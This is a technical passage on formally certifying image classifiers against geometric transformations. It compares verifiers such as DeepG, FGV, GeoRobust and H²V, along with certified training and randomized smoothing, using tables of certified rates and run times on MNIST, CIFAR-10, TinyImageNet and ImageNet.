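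With linear bounds on MNIST rotations of up to 30°, VENUS certified 89 of 98 images (90.8%), compared with 86 (87.8%) for DeepPoly. Batten and colleagues credit the gain to both the tighter verifier and the valid range, but did not test the two separately.

Three images is a small difference for such a large change of verifier. Narrower splits showed that the network is robust on all 98 images. VENUS therefore failed to verify the other nine either because it ran out of time or because the linear bounds include images that no rotation produces, a problem no verifier can fix.

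### Training a network that is easier to certify

Here, the training method changed the certified rate far more than the choice of verifier did. Balunović and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network in six ways and certified each version for shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. Augmentation trains on images randomly shifted by up to 4 pixels. PGD is adversarial training with slight pixel noise. DiffAI trains on provable bounds for the network's output under such noise.

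| Training | Accuracy on unshifted images | Wrong label found | Certified, interval bounds | Certified, linear bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

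The standard network fails on most images, so no verifier could certify more than 48% of them. Augmentation removes nearly all the failures that random testing can find, but half the images remain undecided. Adding PGD to augmentation cuts the undecided share to 22%, but PGD alone barely helps because it doesn't train the network on shifts.

The formula for the loss of margin explains why noise training helps. Noise of size ε on every pixel can lower a weighted sum by ε·Σ|a_i|, and the distance between pixel bounds lowers it by Σ|a_i|·r_i. A network that keeps its margin under noise needs small weights relative to that margin, so loose pixel bounds also take up a smaller share of it. Balunović and colleagues give the same reason without the formula, saying that the extra images in the region act like noise on the pixels.

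Certified geometric training, the method introduced in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, puts the verifier inside the training loop. For each training image, the program picks a random transformation θ and a small range θ ± ν around it. FGV bounds the pixels over that range, and interval arithmetic carries the bounds through the network. The program then forms a worst-case list of scores, with the lower limit for the right class and the upper limit for every other class. The training loss is

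ρ·loss(ordinary scores at θ) + (1 − ρ)·loss(worst-case scores over θ ± ν),

where the weight ρ falls from 1 to 0.5 as training proceeds. One small range per image is enough, because each pass over the data picks new ones and in time they cover the whole parameter box.

This takes little extra computation. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, one pass over MNIST took 3.25 seconds, versus 1.50 with augmentation alone and 16.6 with augmentation and PGD. For 2-pixel shifts, FGV certified 89.8% of the test images for the network with certified training and none for the one trained with PGD and augmentation. DeepG had certified 77% for a network trained that way, so an FGV result near zero can be due more to the intervals than to the network.

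The paper sets its networks and FGV beside the 2019 networks and DeepG. It measures DeepG on 100 test images and FGV on all 10,000, and the certified rates count every test image:

| Images and ranges | 2019 network: accuracy | Certified by DeepG | Certified training: accuracy | Certified by FGV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 99.1% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3% | 34.0% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
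| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2% | 72.0% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 10° | 71.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 42.3% |

The gain is largest for the MNIST combinations with four and five parameters, where linear bounds had performed poorly. FGV divides the five-parameter box into 16,384 splits and still takes only 0.024 seconds per image on the A100. The CIFAR-10 results are mixed, with a clear gain in certified images in only one of the three rows.

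Whether certified training lowers accuracy depends on the baseline. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the network with certified training was about 3 points less accurate than the one trained with augmentation alone, but about 4 points more accurate than the one trained with augmentation and PGD. The width of the training ranges sets the balance between accuracy and the certified rate. For rotation combined with shearing, widening the ranges lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 66.6%, while the certified rate rose from 45.6% to 51.7% and then fell to 50.8%.

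The loss of accuracy from certified training looks much larger on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a seven-layer network with certified training classified 26.0% of the unrotated images correctly, and FGV certified 13.1% for rotations of up to 5°. A larger network classified 32.2% correctly, and 17.4% were certified. The TinyImageNet network from the 2024 verification competition, which had no geometric training, is 59% accurate on the 100 images that Cohen and colleagues tested.

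The paper also reports results for a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road, so its certificate is a range of angles instead of a guarantee that the label is correct. With ordinary training, the certified range for a photograph tilted by up to 2° was 180° wide, which covers every possible answer. With certified training, it was 5.43° wide on average, and the average error on untilted photographs fell from 6.07° to 5.36°. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, gave a lower error of 4.85°, but the certified range was still 178° wide.

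### Larger networks and faster programs

In 2019, Balunović and colleagues certified residual networks with up to 558,000 neurons on an Nvidia V100 GPU, and the network verifier took almost all of the time.

On smaller networks, Cohen and colleagues measured large speed-ups over DeepG. For rotations of up to 30°, for example, the time per MNIST image fell from 210.72 to 0.40 seconds. Super-DeepG ran on a V100 and DeepG on a 20-core Intel Xeon processor, so this 526-fold speed-up reflects both a better algorithm and different hardware. With matched settings, Super-DeepG never certified fewer images than DeepG. Under scaling, it certified 75 CIFAR-10 images and DeepG certified 69, probably because Super-DeepG's correction is smaller for most pixels.

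Super-DeepG's speedup over DeepG may be smaller than Cohen and colleagues measured. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, they timed DeepG at 2,389.70 seconds per image and Super-DeepG at 7.58, a factor of 315. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* timed DeepG on the same task at 78.18 seconds, using a machine with an A100, and reported the same 65% certified. If both tests used the same settings, the factor drops to about 10. The 2019 experiments also used GPUs, which probably sped up the network part. Super-DeepG is faster than DeepG by either timing, and takes only 1.90 seconds with ten samples per fit.

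FGV is a harder competitor. On networks with certified training, Cohen and colleagues adjusted the width of Super-DeepG's splits until both programs certified about the same share, and compared the times on a V100:

| Images and range | Certified by FGV | Time | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 94.2% | 0.0020 s | 94.3% | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 63.2% | 1.04 s | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
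| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 13.1% | 0.79 s | 13.0% | 1.28 s |
| TinyImageNet, shearing 2% | 18.7% | 0.17 s | 19.4% | 0.54 s |
| TinyImageNet, scaling 2% | 15.2% | 0.16 s | 15.9% | 0.48 s |

FGV is 85 times faster on MNIST and two to three times faster on TinyImageNet, so linear bounds have no advantage on networks that suit intervals, but they also work on other networks. For the competition's TinyImageNet network and rotations of up to 5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images in 3.73 seconds each, using 500 splits of 0.02°. FGV certified 10% in about 10 seconds and ran out of memory with finer splits. Its rate had just risen from 2% to 10%, so processing the splits in smaller batches might have raised it further, though this would have taken more time.

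That 18% is a share of all 100 test images. The network classifies 59 of them correctly, so 41 are correct but not certified. It still does better than the seven-layer network with certified training, which had 26% accuracy and 13% certified. With only 100 images, the difference between 18% and 13% could be chance, but the difference in accuracy could not. The paper on certified training concluded that training for a fast, loose verifier is more effective than using a precise one. The TinyImageNet result is evidence against that, at least for transformations with one parameter.

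### Searching the parameters without pixel bounds

A rotation has one parameter and an image has thousands of pixels, so it seems wasteful to describe a region of images. One could instead treat the margin as a function of κ and search for its minimum, as DeepG does with the violation of a pixel bound. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of κ, a cell of width h is safe when the margin at its centre exceeds K·h/2. Each check takes one ordinary run of the network, so the method would suit networks of any kind and size.

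The obstacle is finding a small enough K for a deep network. A few multiplications give a valid slope limit for a pixel curve, but in a deep network simple limits multiply from layer to layer and soon become far too large to be useful. Computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard.

GeoRobust, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), needs no Lipschitz constant K because it is built on DIRECT, a search method from 1993. The program evaluates the margin at the centre of the parameter box and cuts the box into thirds. It then keeps cutting the cells that could contain the minimum for some value of K, running many transformed images through the network at once on a GPU.

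Wang and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the true minimum if the margin is Lipschitz continuous. After T rounds with n parameters, the smallest margin found is within K·(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum, with each parameter range rescaled to length 1. With three parameters, it takes about a million rounds to bring this bound below K/100. K is still unknown, so the formula can't be used to calculate a numerical bound when the program stops.

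At that point GeoRobust reports an estimated lower limit. It takes the centre value of the best cell found so far and subtracts the steepest slope observed anywhere times half the sum of that cell's widths. If the result is above zero, the image counts as verified. But the estimate can be too high, because the observed slopes never exceed the true K and are usually below it, and because the true minimum may lie in another cell. Suppose the margin is 1 at every angle from −20° to 20°, apart from one dip below zero that is 0.1° wide. If the program cuts each range at most five times, its finest cells are 0.16° wide and the dip can fall between two centres. Every observed slope is then zero, and the program reports a lower limit of 1.

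Such a sharp dip may be rare in real networks, and the tests support the estimates. Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with a dense grid search, which gives an upper limit on the share of robust images. The CIFAR-10 figures show how much the guarantees differ, but the DeepG and TSS rates come from earlier papers and were probably measured on different networks.

| Method | Rotation 10° | Rotation 30° | Scaling 30% | What the figure means |
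| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepG | 62.5% | 10.6% | 0.0% | proved |
| TSS (randomized smoothing) | 70.6% | 63.6% | 58.8% | holds with high probability, for a voting classifier |
| GeoRobust | 74.8% | 66.4% | 63.4% | estimated |
| Grid search | 74.8% | 66.4% | 63.4% | no failure found |

GeoRobust matches the grid search exactly in all three columns. This shows that its estimates are seldom far off, but a grid can miss the same narrow dip that GeoRobust misses. GeoRobust is fast at a scale that no sound method for pixel bounds has reached. On ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, a standard large classifier, it took 2.4 seconds per image for one parameter and 4.5 for four on an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU. For rotations of up to 20° combined with scaling and shifts, it counted 46% of the images as verified, the same as the grid search, on a network with 74% accuracy.

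Randomized smoothing, used by TSS and by Fischer and colleagues, replaces the network with a majority vote of its predictions on randomly transformed copies of the input. Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the correct label gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes. Then it still wins after any further rotation smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 10° and p = 0.9, that is 12.8°.

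For real images, the program has to allow for interpolation error. It also has to estimate p from a finite number of votes, and an unlucky sample can make it certify an image wrongly. More votes can make that chance as small as the user wants, but not zero, so *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* calls these certificates unsound. The paper also points out that the voting classifier may need up to 10,000 runs of the network for each image in everyday use, whereas a network with a deterministic certificate needs one.

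The newest search method is H²V, which Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, apply to networks as large as ResNet152 and vision transformers on ImageNet, and to classifiers of video. It follows a Hilbert curve, a single line that winds through the whole parameter box, and so turns a search over several parameters into a search along one line. A small step along the curve can make a comparatively large jump in the box. With d parameters, a step of length t can change κ by an amount proportional to t^(1/d), so the Lipschitz condition turns into a weaker one, a Hölder condition:

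|margin(s) − margin(t)| ≤ H·|s − t|^(1/d).

H²V estimates and refines the constant H as it searches, which raises the same difficulty as GeoRobust's slopes. Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound and exclude it because they need deterministic guarantees. Zhang and colleagues agree that such a search could in theory stop at a local minimum and return a wrong result. But they identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and outside those conditions they use rules of thumb to keep the risk small. They found no wrong results on a large set of problems from the verification competition and from SoundnessBench, a collection of problems with hidden counterexamples used to catch verifiers that certify false properties.

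The two descriptions are compatible. A result from H²V is a proof where the conditions hold and strong evidence elsewhere, so "unsound" is a fair description of the method in general but not of every result. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also co-wrote the paper by Durand and colleagues, which uses sound pixel bounds for camera motion. The sound method worked on images of at most a few thousand pixel values, whereas H²V handles full-size photographs.
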